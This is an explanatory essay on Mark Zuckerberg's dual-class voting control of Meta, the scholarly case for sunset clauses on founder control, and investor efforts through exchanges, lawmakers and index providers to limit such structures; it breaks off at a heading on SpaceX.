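# The case against perpetual founder control, applied to Meta's AI spending

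## How Zuckerberg controls Meta with 13% of its shares

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is both chairman and chief executive. He owns about 13% of Meta's shares but casts about 61% of the votes at shareholder meetings, so he decides who runs the company even though public investors own most of it. Meta's charter sets no end date for his control. Several scholars of corporate governance think that founders' control in general should end unless the other shareholders agree to renew it. Meta has become an important test of their argument because Zuckerberg is using his control to spend very large sums on artificial intelligence.

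A share of common stock is a unit of ownership in a company that gives its holder an equal part of any dividend and normally one vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and oversees the largest commitments. They also vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the company's basic legal document. At Meta, all twelve directors stand for election every year. If each share carried one vote, the owners of the 87% of shares that Zuckerberg doesn't hold could replace the board at any annual meeting, and the new board could replace him.

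They cannot do so because Meta has dual-class stock, in which one class of shares carries more votes per share than another. Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq exchange, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each and do not trade. The two classes have the same economic rights. Meta plans to add Class C shares, which carry no votes, in January 2027. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that companies send to shareholders before an annual meeting, reports that on April 1, 2026, there were 2,196.0 million Class A shares and 342.4 million Class B shares, and that Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares.

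### The voting arithmetic

Suppose that a fraction b of all shares carries ten votes each, and that one person holds all of those shares and no others. For every share in the company, that person has 10b votes and everyone else together has 1 − b. The holder's part of the total is

10b / (10b + 1 − b) = 10b / (1 + 9b).

With b at 13.4%, this comes to 1.34 / 2.206, or about 61%. Meta reports 60.8%, which allows for the few Class B shares that other people hold. A majority requires 10b to exceed 1 − b, so b must be above one eleventh, or 9.1%. Even 5% of the shares would carry 34% of the votes.

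Zuckerberg is therefore a controlling shareholder, with enough votes to elect the board and decide most matters alone. His wedge, the gap between his share of the votes and his share of the equity, is about 47 percentage points. He needs about 231 million Class B shares, one eleventh of all Meta's shares, to keep his majority. He holds 342 million, so he could sell roughly a third of them without losing it.

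Zuckerberg can use this control without a shareholder meeting. In October 2026, seven of his holding companies, which together held 56.1% of the votes, approved the Class C plan by written consent. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to other shareholders, said that no meeting would be held and that they did not need to act.

### What moves his share of the votes

Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes falls when he sells Class B shares. Each one becomes a Class A share on sale, so he gives up ten votes and the buyer receives one. *Zuckerberg weighed leaving California over the wealth tax* (Gerut, 2026) explains that many companies impose this condition to keep outsiders from buying control.

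His share of the votes also falls when Meta issues new Class A shares to pay employees, buy companies or raise money. Increasing the total number of shares by 1% lowers it by only about 0.3 percentage points. If nothing else changed, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, more than half as many as now exist, before he lost his majority.

Buybacks increase Zuckerberg's share of the votes, because repurchasing Class A shares reduces the total number of votes but not his. Gerut reports that Zuckerberg's share rose from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in 2026, and attributes part of the rise to buybacks. Meta spent $26.26 billion on buybacks in 2025, but made none in the fourth quarter and has not resumed them since.

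Buybacks probably contributed less to Zuckerberg's share of the votes than sales by other early insiders, though. In 2015, Class B holders had about 74% of the votes and Zuckerberg had 55% (Fortune, 2015), so other insiders held a large block of ten-vote shares, which became one-vote shares when they sold them. Facebook (2016), as Meta was then called, reported 551.3 million Class B shares in January 2016, about 209 million more than in April 2026. Over the same period, the total number of votes fell from 7.8 billion to 5.6 billion. If all 209 million shares converted, they explain about 1.9 billion of that 2.2 billion drop. (Some of them were Zuckerberg's own, which reduced his votes, and buybacks removed more than the remaining 0.3 billion votes because they also offset the stock that employees received.) As a result, he now has a larger share of the votes than in 2015, with slightly less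 of the equity.

### The 2016 plan for nonvoting shares

A decade ago Zuckerberg seemed likely to lose control gradually, because he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares. According to KTMC, a law firm that later sued over the matter, he owned 15% of the equity in 2015 and could part with only about $6 billion of stock before his share of the votes fell below 50.1%.

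Facebook's lawyers suggested a way around this, and the company announced it in April 2016. Shareholders would receive two new Class C shares, with the same economic rights but no vote, for every Class A or Class B share they held. Facebook's *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) presented the plan as a way to let Zuckerberg pursue his philanthropy while keeping a structure that had served shareholders well. The company tied the arrangement to his staying in an active leadership role.

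The dividend would have tripled the number of shares, with votes attached to only a third of them. Zuckerberg could then have sold every Class C share without losing any votes. KTMC calculated that he could have given away about $35 billion of stock and kept control with 4% of the company. He now owns almost all Class B shares, so the same plan would let him keep control with 3% (one eleventh of one third).

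A special committee of independent directors negotiated the terms with Zuckerberg on the company's behalf. One member was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is still on Meta's board. According to court documents reported in Bloomberg's *Facebook Scraps New Share Class in Rare Win for Investors* (2017), he passed Zuckerberg information about the committee's progress and concerns during the talks. The committee won some limits on Zuckerberg's ability to keep his votes if he left the company. KTMC alleged that these limits meant little because he could take unlimited leave to work in government.

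Shareholders unaffiliated with Zuckerberg voted heavily against the plan in June 2016, but his own votes carried it. KTMC puts the opposition at 80% of the public votes cast. The opinion piece *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* (Libbey, 2026) puts it at more than 70% of disinterested shares. The two figures may use different denominators.

KTMC sued on behalf of AP7, a Swedish national pension fund, and asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to block the new nonvoting shares. It argued that these would trade 2% to 5% below Class A shares, and that companies lose value when the gap widens between a controlling shareholder's voting power and economic stake. It estimated the total harm to Class A holders at more than $10 billion, but no court ruled on that estimate. Facebook withdrew the plan on September 22, 2017, four days before the start of a trial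 at which Zuckerberg was due to testify.

Zuckerberg explained, according to Bloomberg, that the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for 20 years or more. KTMC disagreed. It estimated that he could give away only about $10 billion before he had to choose between his pledge and his majority, and it told investors that the case had preserved their expectation that his control would one day end. The evidence so far supports Zuckerberg, who nine years later has a larger share of the votes than when the case began.

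Google had a similar fight earlier, with a different result. In 2012, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, proposed nonvoting Class C shares. More than 85% of the Class A votes cast were against the proposal, Libbey writes, but the founders had enough votes to pass it. Shareholders sued Google too, but it settled in 2013 and issued the shares in April 2014. The settlement gave shareholders additional governance protections and possible compensation if the new stock traded at a discount. At both companies, the other shareholders' votes did not change the outcome, and anything they gained came through litigation.

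### How outside shareholders vote

Meta shareholders have also tried to remove the ten-vote shares. At the annual meeting on May 27, 2026, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, asked the board to give every share one vote, phasing out the extra votes over seven years or another period the board could justify. Its supporting statement listed privacy settlements, regulatory fines and, among newer complaints, "uncontrolled AI spending". The proposal was non-binding, so even a majority vote would not have changed the charter.

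Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports 1,312.7 million votes for the proposal and 3,647.7 million against, or about 26% support. Meta does not publish results by share class, so Class A support can only be estimated. Holders of 342.3 million Class B shares, with 3,423.1 million votes, were present or voted by proxy. If all of those votes went against the proposal, only 224.6 million of the votes against came from Class A shares, and support among Class A votes cast was 1,312.7 / (1,312.7 + 224.6), or about 85%.

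The assumption is safe here because Zuckerberg holds nearly every Class B share. If all the other Class B holders had voted in favor, the estimate would still round to 85%. Low turnout does not explain the result, since the votes in favor equal about 60% of all Class A shares, including those whose owners did not vote.

The same subtraction works for other items on the ballot, if one assumes that the Class B votes always followed the board's recommendation.

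| Item, May 2026 | For (millions) | Against or withheld (millions) | Estimated support among Class A votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 1,312.7 | 3,647.7 | 85% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 1,347.0 | 3,615.6 | 87% |
| Publish results by share class | 998.8 | 3,964.0 | 65% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as director | 4,650.2 | 318.5 | 79% |

Most Class A votes favored taking away Zuckerberg's extra votes (first row), but most also favored keeping him on the board (last row). Many investors seem content to have him in charge but would like the power to remove him if they change their minds.

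The 2026 result is in line with earlier years. Open MIC, an activist shareholder group, estimated outside support for equal voting at 83% in 2018, and its *Facebook Investors Begin to Revolt Against Mark Zuckerberg* gives the same figure for 2019. The proponents put outside support at 84% in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in an investor network's database of proposals, and at 88% in 2025. They do not explain their method, so the apparent drop from 88% to 85% may not be a real change of opinion. Total support, including Zuckerberg's votes, was 25.8% in 2025 and slightly higher in 2026.

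### The board's defense

The board recommended a vote against the proposal. In the proxy statement, it says that it regularly reviews the capital structure and still considers it to be in shareholders' interests, and that the structure lets directors and managers concentrate on the long term. It adds that "various studies" have found that multi-class structures do not hinder performance and can support strong results, but it names none of them.

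It also argues that independent directors already protect the outside shareholders. Every director except Zuckerberg counts as independent under Nasdaq's rules, only independent directors sit on the board's committees, and they meet without management at each regular board meeting. The lead independent director, former diplomat Robert Kimmitt, can call board meetings and add agenda items, to counterbalance Zuckerberg's power as both chairman and chief executive.

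These arrangements give directors a chance to disagree with Zuckerberg, but he still decides who is elected. Independence under exchange rules concerns a director's ties to the company, and even a director with no such ties needs Zuckerberg's votes to keep the seat. He can also keep a director whom the other shareholders reject. In May 2026, by the same subtraction as before, about 56% of the Class A votes were withheld from John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor, but he won re-election with 83% of the total vote.

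## Why Bebchuk and Kastiel say founder control should expire

Scholars have argued for decades over whether companies should be free to go public with dual-class stock. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, a 2017 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School and Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University asked instead what happens to the structure in the years after the initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. They argue that the benefits of a founder's control tend to fade and the drawbacks tend to grow, but that the founder has reason to keep control even when it has become inefficient. Someone could therefore think Facebook was right to go public with dual-class stock and still object that the structure has no end date.

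### Fading benefits and rising costs

The main benefit of founder control is that a founder may see value where investors do not. Goshen and Hamdani (2016) give the best-known version of this defense in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. Entrepreneurs often cannot prove to investors that an unusual idea will work, so they need the power to continue when investors would have stopped them. If the idea succeeds, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares. Goshen and Hamdani argue that founders hold control to increase the company's total value, and that the law should protect both that control and the other shareholders.

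Bebchuk and Kastiel can grant that most of this is true at the time of the IPO. But the founder's advantage depends on how well one person suits one business, and both change. Their leading example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS. In 2016, at 93 and severely ill, he still would not give up control. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) describes what followed at the two companies. His daughter Shari fought both boards over his votes, both chief executives left, and both boards changed.

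A defender of founders can reply that someone who had one good unorthodox idea may have another, and that investors will be no better at judging the second. Fisch and Solomon observed in 2019 that the founders of Facebook and Google still seemed to be creating value, six and fourteen years after their IPOs. So the first step in the argument describes a tendency, with large exceptions. But founder control also protects a bad second idea. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns of the founder who pursues a "costly, fanciful vision" that increases his personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk.

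The costs rise partly because founders sell shares without giving up control. Google's founders cut their combined equity from 28% in 2004 to 11.9% in 2015, while their votes rose from 32% to more than 55%. Venture capital funds had sold their ten-vote shares faster than the founders, much as other early insiders did at Facebook.

Inheritance is another problem that appears later. Meta's charter lets Zuckerberg pass his ten-vote shares to his heirs, and Fisch and Solomon see little reason to expect a founder's heirs to share his talent. Moore (2019), in *Designing Dual Class Sunsets*, would therefore end control when the founder transfers the shares. That rule would protect only the person whose vision justified the control. It would not have helped at Viacom, where the founder himself had stayed too long. Zuckerberg is 42, so under such a rule he could keep control of Meta for decades.

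### Why a controller keeps control too long

If control has become inefficient, ending it would raise the value of the company, and the founder's own shares would gain too. The third step explains why he may still refuse. Let *a* be his fraction of the equity, G the gain in company value from ending his control, and B his private benefits of control, meaning whatever he gains from control that other shareholders do not share. He keeps control whenever

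*a* × G < B.

Suppose a founder owns *a* = 13.4% of a company, about Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, and ending his control would add $100 billion to its value (an invented figure, not an estimate for Meta). His shares would gain $13.4 billion and everyone else's would gain $86.6 billion. If he values control at more than $13.4 billion, he keeps it, and the other shareholders miss out on their $86.6 billion gain.

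A controller's private benefits can include more than money. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018) apply the same inequality to six kinds of decision. A controller may have the company buy assets from him at a bad price, send good opportunities to another company he owns, stay on as chief executive when someone else would do better, or reject a good offer for the company. He may expand the company to increase his own power and stature. He may also choose a strategy because it improves his legacy or moves the world in a direction he favors.

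Courts can police self-dealing, but they rarely hold anyone to account for bad strategy, because a board with a majority of independent directors usually protects both the controller and itself. *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the example of Uber, whose directors failed to look into evidence that an acquisition involved technology stolen from Google. Uber later settled Google's claims with stock valued at $245 million.

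In principle, the other shareholders could buy the founder out. In the example above, if he valued control at $15 billion, they could pay him $5 billion on top of his $13.4 billion gain and keep more than $80 billion for themselves. But Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that when someone buys a whole company, Delaware courts limit the controller's ability to take a higher price per share than the other shareholders. Fisch and Solomon note that he can usually sell his own block at a premium, but that may just give control to someone new.

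The inequality shows when a founder would keep control too long, but not how often this happens, because nobody can observe B. Bebchuk and Kastiel also concede in a footnote that a small stake may have one advantage. An owner with most of his wealth in one company may be too cautious for shareholders who own hundreds of companies and would like each to take more risk. A founder who has sold some of his shares may be bolder. Bebchuk and Kastiel think this advantage still has to be weighed against the costs of unchecked control, but it matters for any company making a large and uncertain bet.

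### Did investors already pay for this?

Some scholars reject the whole complaint because nobody forced investors to buy. They argue that the charter disclosed the founder's control, so buyers paid less for their shares and the founder bore the expected cost himself. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the general case for this freedom of contract in 1989.

How well the price reflects the cost depends on bargaining power and on whether investors can accurately value a governance term whose worst effects may be decades away. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) traces the rise of founder-dominated companies to venture capital. Companies can now raise so much money privately that the IPO is often mainly a way for early backers to cash out, not to raise funds. Founders who don't need the public's money can set terms that public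 investors would not have chosen.

Even perfect pricing would answer only part of the argument. A discount compensates the buyers, which makes the deal less unfair to them, but it does not improve how the company is run in its twentieth year. It also does not protect them when the controller changes the terms later, as Google's founders did with their nonvoting shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel say such changes should worry even people who would allow any structure at an IPO, because investors set their price based on the original terms.

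### A time limit and a vote

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause, a charter term that ends unequal voting after a fixed time or on a stated event. They suggest ten or fifteen years from the IPO, after which every share would carry one vote unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller approved an extension. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, later proposed seven years.

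Fisch and Solomon's first objection is that any expiration date is arbitrary. Companies have chosen periods from three years to twenty with no visible link to their business or their founders. Workday, a software company, adopted a twenty-year sunset when its founders were 71 and 46. A bad founder can do a lot of damage in seven years, while a good one may need more than fifteen. The R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) also argues that a mandatory seven-year limit would end some structures too early.

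A known end date may also lead the founder to behave worse in the final years. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, calls the end date a "sharp cliff". As it approaches, the founder has more reason to take what he can while he still has control. He might move opportunities to his other ventures or arrange a sale that rewards him personally. The possibility of an extension should reduce this risk, since a founder who wants one has a reason to treat the other shareholders well, but it doesn't restrain a founder who expects to lose the vote.

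Fisch and Solomon distrust the vote as well. Outside shareholders would gain control by voting no, and control is valuable in itself, so they might end a structure that still benefits the company. The reason for protecting founders was also that investors cannot judge their long-term plans, and there is little reason to expect investors who couldn't do so at the IPO to manage it ten years later.

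The second point is harder to answer, but it is weaker than it seems. Although investors in year ten may be unable to assess the founder's next idea, they have ten years of evidence about his judgment. On the first point, outside shareholders own most of the equity, so they would bear most of the loss if they drove away a good founder. Ending his extra votes also does not mean dismissing him, as the Class A votes for Zuckerberg's re-election suggest.

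Fisch and Solomon prefer clauses triggered by events but would not make them mandatory. In *Sunrise, Sunset* (2018), Winden distinguishes seven triggers: a date, a fall in the founder's stake, his death or incapacity, his departure from the company, a transfer of his shares, poor performance, and a breach of his legal duties. In his sample of 139 dual-class companies, 18% had a time limit, as did 32% of those that had gone public since 2010. Another common clause ended control when the founder's stake fell below a threshold, most often 10%. No company had a clause triggered by a breach of duty.

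These clauses are tied more closely to the causes of the problem than a time limit is, but each applies only to the event it names. If a healthy founder keeps his shares and his job but his judgment declines, at most the performance clause would apply, whereas a periodic vote would cover that case.

The vote may change less than either side expects. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that celebrated chief executives have power over their boards even without formal control, because directors and investors believe the company needs them. Such a founder might run the company much as before if all shares had equal votes. A sunset would matter most once directors and investors stopped believing the company needed its founder.

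### When the founder's stake shrinks

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* argues that the size of a founder's stake matters, as well as how long he has had control. Bebchuk and Kastiel compare three kinds of company. Where ownership is widely spread, managers own little but can lose their jobs. A majority owner cannot lose control, but he bears most of the cost of his mistakes. A founder with a small stake and a majority of the votes cannot be removed either, and he bears only a small part of that cost.

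The danger grows faster as the stake gets smaller. The inequality implies that a controller will accept any loss to the company below B / *a*. For a private benefit of $100 million, a founder with 25% of the equity will accept a loss of up to $400 million, and one with 5% will accept up to $2 billion. Reducing the stake from 30% to 25% raises the limit by only $67 million, while reducing it from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion.

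With his stake in Meta, Zuckerberg can gain from a decision that loses the company up to $7.50 for each dollar of private benefit he receives. The figure would be $11 if he held 9.1%, the lowest stake that gives him a majority of the votes under the present structure, and $33 if he held the 3% that a repeat of the 2016 plan would permit.

Bebchuk and Kastiel also calculated how small these stakes could become. They read the charters of 122 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks, whose controllers had secure control in 2017, and worked out how much stock each controller could sell without losing that control.

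| Controller's share of the equity | Companies in 2017 | Companies where existing terms allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% or less | 18.9% | 91.8% |
| 10% or less | 9.8% | 81.2% |
| 5% or less | 1.6% | 30.3% |

Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was an extreme case. Its two young founders each held about 18% of the equity after the IPO and could have cut their stakes to 1.4% each while keeping joint control. Few controllers had used this freedom to sell, so the last column measures what charters permit and is not a forecast. Taxes and the wish to keep some money in the company may deter them from selling.

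Existing sunset clauses based on ownership seldom prevented such sales. Of the 122 companies, 69 had no such clause, and 41 of the other 53 set the threshold at 10% or lower. A founder with ten-vote shares loses his majority at about that level anyway, so the clause does little to limit his control. Bebchuk and Kastiel discuss stricter thresholds, caps on votes per share and limits on nonvoting stock. *How Sunset Clauses Can Soften the Negative Effects of Tenure-Based Shareholder Voting* (Passador, 2025) also favors ownership-based clauses, for companies that give extra votes to long-term holders. It argues that control should shrink as the controller's real economic stake does.

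Bebchuk and Kastiel disclose that Bebchuk submitted an expert report in the litigation over Facebook's 2016 plan and that Kastiel did research for it.

### What happens to dual-class companies as they age

The best-known evidence on the wedge comes from Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, who studied US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. They measured value by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets, and adjusted it for industry. Value rose with the insiders' share of the equity and fell with their share of the votes. The pattern was clearest where insiders had voting control but less than half of the equity.

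Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie looked for the reasons in the same sample. At companies with wider wedges, chief executives earned more and made value-destroying acquisitions more often. Capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) also added less to shareholder value. Both studies support the inequality. But they compare companies with different wedges, so they provide little evidence about age.

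Three other studies deal with age directly:

- Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, by IPO year and other characteristics, over 1980 to 2015. The dual-class companies had higher valuations at the IPO, on average, but the premium vanished after about six to nine years. The wedge grew over the same period.
- Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely also used matched pairs and put the turning point at about eleven years. As dual-class companies matured, their profit margins and labor productivity fell by more than those of single-class companies, and their innovation slowed faster.
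- Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, published a preliminary analysis in February 2018. He compared dual-class companies that had sunset clauses with those that did not. Their valuations began to diverge two years after the IPO, and after seven years or more the companies with perpetual control traded at a significant discount.

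These results fit the 2017 argument but don't identify the right date for a sunset. When a premium disappears, the average dual-class company is worth about as much as its single-class match, not less. The averages also include companies whose founders were still worth protecting, which is why Bebchuk and Kastiel want a vote at the end of the period.

Fisch and Solomon doubt that any of the studies isolates the effect of dual-class stock. Companies choose their own structure, and a founder who expects trouble has more reason to protect himself from shareholders, so poor results later might reflect that trouble rather than his voting control. Matching companies helps only if it accounts for the differences that affect results. Jackson's comparison has the same weakness, because companies that accept a sunset may be better governed in other ways. Much of the data also comes from before Google's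 IPO in 2004, when dual-class companies were more typically family and media businesses. In 2019, most technology companies with dual-class stock had been public for less than eleven years. Many have now passed that age, so researchers can test the pattern on companies much more like Meta.

Bobby Reddy, a legal scholar at Cambridge, makes a different criticism in *More Than Meets the Eye* (2021). He argues that the evidence against dual-class companies is mostly about valuation, or what investors will pay for them, and that they look considerably better on operating performance and stock returns. A study by the index provider MSCI also found that stocks with unequal voting rights beat the market from November 2007 to August 2017, and that leaving them out of its indexes would have reduced investors' returns by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

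The two sets of findings can both be true. If investors dislike a structure, they pay less for the shares, and those who buy at the lower price earn more when the company does well. Neither high returns nor a low valuation therefore proves whether founder control helped or hurt the company. The current evidence supports a link between a wide wedge and lower value better than it supports any particular number of years for founder control to last.

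### Costs that fall on other people

All of these studies measure gains and losses to shareholders. The legal scholar Gregory Shill argues that dual-class stock also harms society. The fight over Viacom, for example, hurt employees and suppliers, and Fisch and Solomon note that even an efficient IPO market would not have reflected that harm in the share price, because the people who suffered it were not buying shares.

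A sunset may not prevent this kind of harm. It moves votes from the founder to the other shareholders, who also profit when a company makes money at the expense of outsiders. Funds that own the whole market have some reason to object if one company's conduct harms the others they hold, but much less if it harms people who own no stock. Meta's shareholders bore the privacy settlements and fines behind the 2026 proposal only because regulators and courts had made the company pay.

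## How investors tried to limit founder control through exchanges, indexes and law

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII) has led the American campaign to make founder control expire. Its members are mainly pension funds for public, corporate and union employees, but also include foundations, endowments and public bodies that invest money. They managed about $5.2 trillion in 2026, according to CII's letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). CII's first policy when it began in 1985 was "one share, one vote".

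Founders with a majority of the votes can defeat any shareholder proposal to change the charter, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII) therefore asked stock exchanges, lawmakers, regulators and the firms that compile stock indexes to limit founder control from outside the company.

### The exchanges

To list its shares on an exchange, a company must meet the exchange's listing standards, which could include a sunset. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) generally required one share, one vote until the 1980s. It dropped the rule to stay competitive with Nasdaq, which accepted dual-class companies.

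In October 2012, CII asked both exchanges to stop listing new companies with unequal voting rights. CII counted 20 such companies among the 170 that went public between January 2010 and March 2012, according to Posner's *CII Advocates that New Companies with Dual-class Common be Ineligible for Listing*. CII also pointed out that London and Hong Kong barred these structures. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed the request, but neither exchange responded.

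CII then moved toward a compromise. In 2016, its members approved a policy that companies should go public with equal voting rights, and that those with unequal rights should equalize them within three to five years. In October 2018, it petitioned the two exchanges for a looser rule, under which a newly listed company's charter would have to convert all its stock to one share, one vote within seven years of the IPO. Shareholders could extend the unequal structure for up to seven years at a time if a majority of the outstanding shares in each class approved, counting one vote per share.

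In *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions*, Bertsch, Borrus and Mahoney justify the seven-year limit partly by research that found problems emerging five to nine years after an IPO. They also note that companies were already choosing similar periods. Among companies that went public with a time limit, the average fell from 10.3 years in 2016 to 7.0 in 2018, but the group was small, with only 25 companies since 2004.

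An extension would have been hard to win because the rule counted outstanding shares, not votes cast, so not voting would in effect have been a vote against the founder. Holders of about 70% of Meta's Class A shares voted for or against equal voting in May 2026. At that turnout, a founder would need about 71% of the Class A votes cast to win an extension.

Neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq adopted the sunset rule. An NYSE spokesperson told IR Impact, in *CII ramps up pursuit of dual-class sunsets* (2019), that denying companies flexibility would lead more of them to stay private. Nasdaq also defended flexible share structures as a way to give all investors access to growth companies. This argument has some merit, because the public cannot buy shares in a company that never lists. But exchanges also earn fees from listings, and if only one of them required a sunset, founders could choose the other.

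Exchanges also compete internationally. Hong Kong, Singapore and London have all dropped their bans on dual-class listings in the past decade, according to *Senate takes aim, gently, at tech companies' supervoting stock* (Hoffman, 2026). When Hong Kong changed its rules in 2018, it decided against a time limit on unequal voting rights, partly because US exchanges had none, according to Bertsch and colleagues. Two of the exchanges that CII held up as examples in 2012 have thus moved closer to the US position.

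### The SEC, Delaware and Congress

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the exchanges, but it may lack the power to make them require sunsets. A federal appeals court struck down a narrower SEC rule from 1988, which would have stopped listed companies from taking votes away from existing shareholders but still allowed dual-class IPOs. In October 2019, CII acknowledged the doubts about the SEC's power and asked the agency to seek explicit authority from Congress.

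CII also proposed amending Delaware's corporation statute, which governs many of the largest US companies, including Meta. According to the National Law Review, the amendment would have required public companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of their IPO, shareholders' adoption of the structure, or a vote by each share class to extend it. Delaware has not enacted the amendment.

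States also have a competitive reason to refuse mandatory sunsets, because companies can choose where to incorporate. Hirst and Kastiel (2019) argue in *Corporate Governance by Index Exclusion* that this pressure leads states, like exchanges, to favor insiders over outside investors. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A mandatory sunset in Delaware would give other founders a reason to move theirs.

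A federal law would avoid this problem by covering every US exchange and state at once. Maine (2021) reports that CII sent the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee its own draft bill in 2021. A House committee circulated a similar draft at a hearing in March 2022. *CII and CalSTRS support mark-up of bill on multi-class stock companies* (Tonkovic, 2022) describes a seven-year sunset, renewable by shareholders, for newly listed companies. Robert Jackson, the former SEC commissioner, testified in favor. CII supported the draft partly because it would shift authority over governance standards from the exchanges to the SEC. CII said the exchanges had an "acute conflict of interest" between their business and their regulatory duties.

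No such bill has become law, and Congress has since concentrated on disclosure. The House passed a disclosure bill in 2023, but it later stalled. In July 2025 the House passed another, the *Enhancing Multi-Class Share Disclosures Act*, which would make companies report the percentage of shares and of votes held by each director, top executive and large shareholder. The House also included a disclosure provision in the INVEST Act, a larger package of securities legislation that had gone to a Senate committee by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act* (2026). A Democratic and a Republican senator together introduced a disclosure bill in February 2026.

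Such laws could help investors at companies that report these figures poorly, but they would make little difference at Meta, which already publishes Zuckerberg's share of the equity and the votes.

### Snap and the index providers

A stock index is a weighted list of companies, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies. An index fund buys the companies on the list in the same proportions to match the index's return, so its manager can't sell a company's shares in response to poor governance. Funds tracking the S&P 500 held $5.4 trillion at the end of 2020 (Winden 2024, *Regulation by Indexation?*). Investors hoped that if an index excluded dual-class companies, founders would give up their extra votes to gain access to that money.

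In March 2017, Snap became the first company to offer the public only nonvoting shares in an IPO, which valued it at $24 billion. Within days, investors responded by asking S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI to keep Snap out of their indexes, as Reuters reported in *Investor Group Seeks to Ban Snap From Indexes Over Voting Rights* (2017). Those two firms and FTSE Russell, the other large index provider, reviewed their rules but reached different decisions.

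S&P Dow Jones Indices adopted the strictest rule. From July 31, 2017, it admitted no new companies with multiple share classes to the S&P 500, S&P MidCap 400 or S&P SmallCap 600. Existing members, including Facebook and Google, could stay.

FTSE Russell instead required public shareholders to hold more than 5% of a company's votes, and gave existing members until September 2022 to comply. At a typical company with ten-vote shares, the public would need to own about 34% of the stock for the company to pass, according to Fenwick's *New Index Rules Likely to Significantly Impact Tech Companies*. The rule excluded companies like Snap but did not limit the gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the equity. A company whose founder held 10% of the equity and 94% of the votes could pass, as long as public shareholders held the rest.

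MSCI did not decide until October 2018, when it chose to keep dual-class companies in its broad indexes. It argued that a broad index should represent everything investors can buy, and that excluding these companies would make investors miss the companies' growth. For clients who disagreed, it created separate indexes that took voting rights into account.

Some of CII's members shared MSCI's concern about breadth. In the 2018 petitions, CII said that exchange rules requiring sunsets would largely remove the need for index exclusions. The exchanges never adopted those rules, but S&P Dow Jones Indices dropped its exclusion on April 17, 2023. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) referred only to changing markets, investor sentiment and consultation responses, and did not say which arguments had persuaded it.

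### Why exclusion had little effect

Winden found that more than 140 companies went public with dual-class stock after S&P decided in 2017 to bar new dual-class companies from the S&P 500, and considers the rule a failure. One of them, Airbnb, listed in 2020 and joined the index in September 2023, five months after S&P reversed the rule.

Hirst and Kastiel think the index rules had a small effect. They compared IPOs before and after the rules changed and found that founders used dual-class structures somewhat less often. More of the companies that did use them included a time limit, and by mid-2019 no company had followed Snap in selling nonvoting shares at its IPO. CII's counts are consistent with these findings: dual-class companies made up 19% of US-based IPOs in 2017 and 12% in the first nine and a half months of 2018. But Snap's shares had also performed badly, which could have discouraged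 imitators even without the index rules.

Any decline did not last. A record 41% of companies that went public in 2025 had dual-class stock, according to data that Hoffman obtained from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Ritter's count may not be comparable with CII's, and the S&P rule had ended by then, so the figure is not evidence of how well the rule worked while it was in force.

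The weak effect makes sense if joining an index adds little to a company's value. Winden cites Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, who found that the average price gain from joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.6% in the 1990s to 0.8% between 2010 and 2020. In an earlier study with Andrew Baker, Winden found no statistically significant fall in the share prices of excluded companies around S&P's announcement.

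Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality suggests that even a real loss might not deter a founder. If exclusion cut a $100 billion company's value by 0.8%, a founder with 13.4% of the equity would lose only about $107 million, which may be less than control is worth to him.

Timing weakens the incentive further. A new company usually has to wait before it can enter the S&P 500, and even then the selection committee may not choose it. Hirst and Kastiel point out that a founder can therefore go public with extra votes, keep them during the wait, and give them up later if membership seems worth it.

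Ritter offers a simpler explanation for why reform has stalled. Dual-class stocks have performed well, so investors have not demanded a large discount to hold them. That performance makes investors less willing to avoid these stocks, whether or not founder control caused it.

### SpaceX

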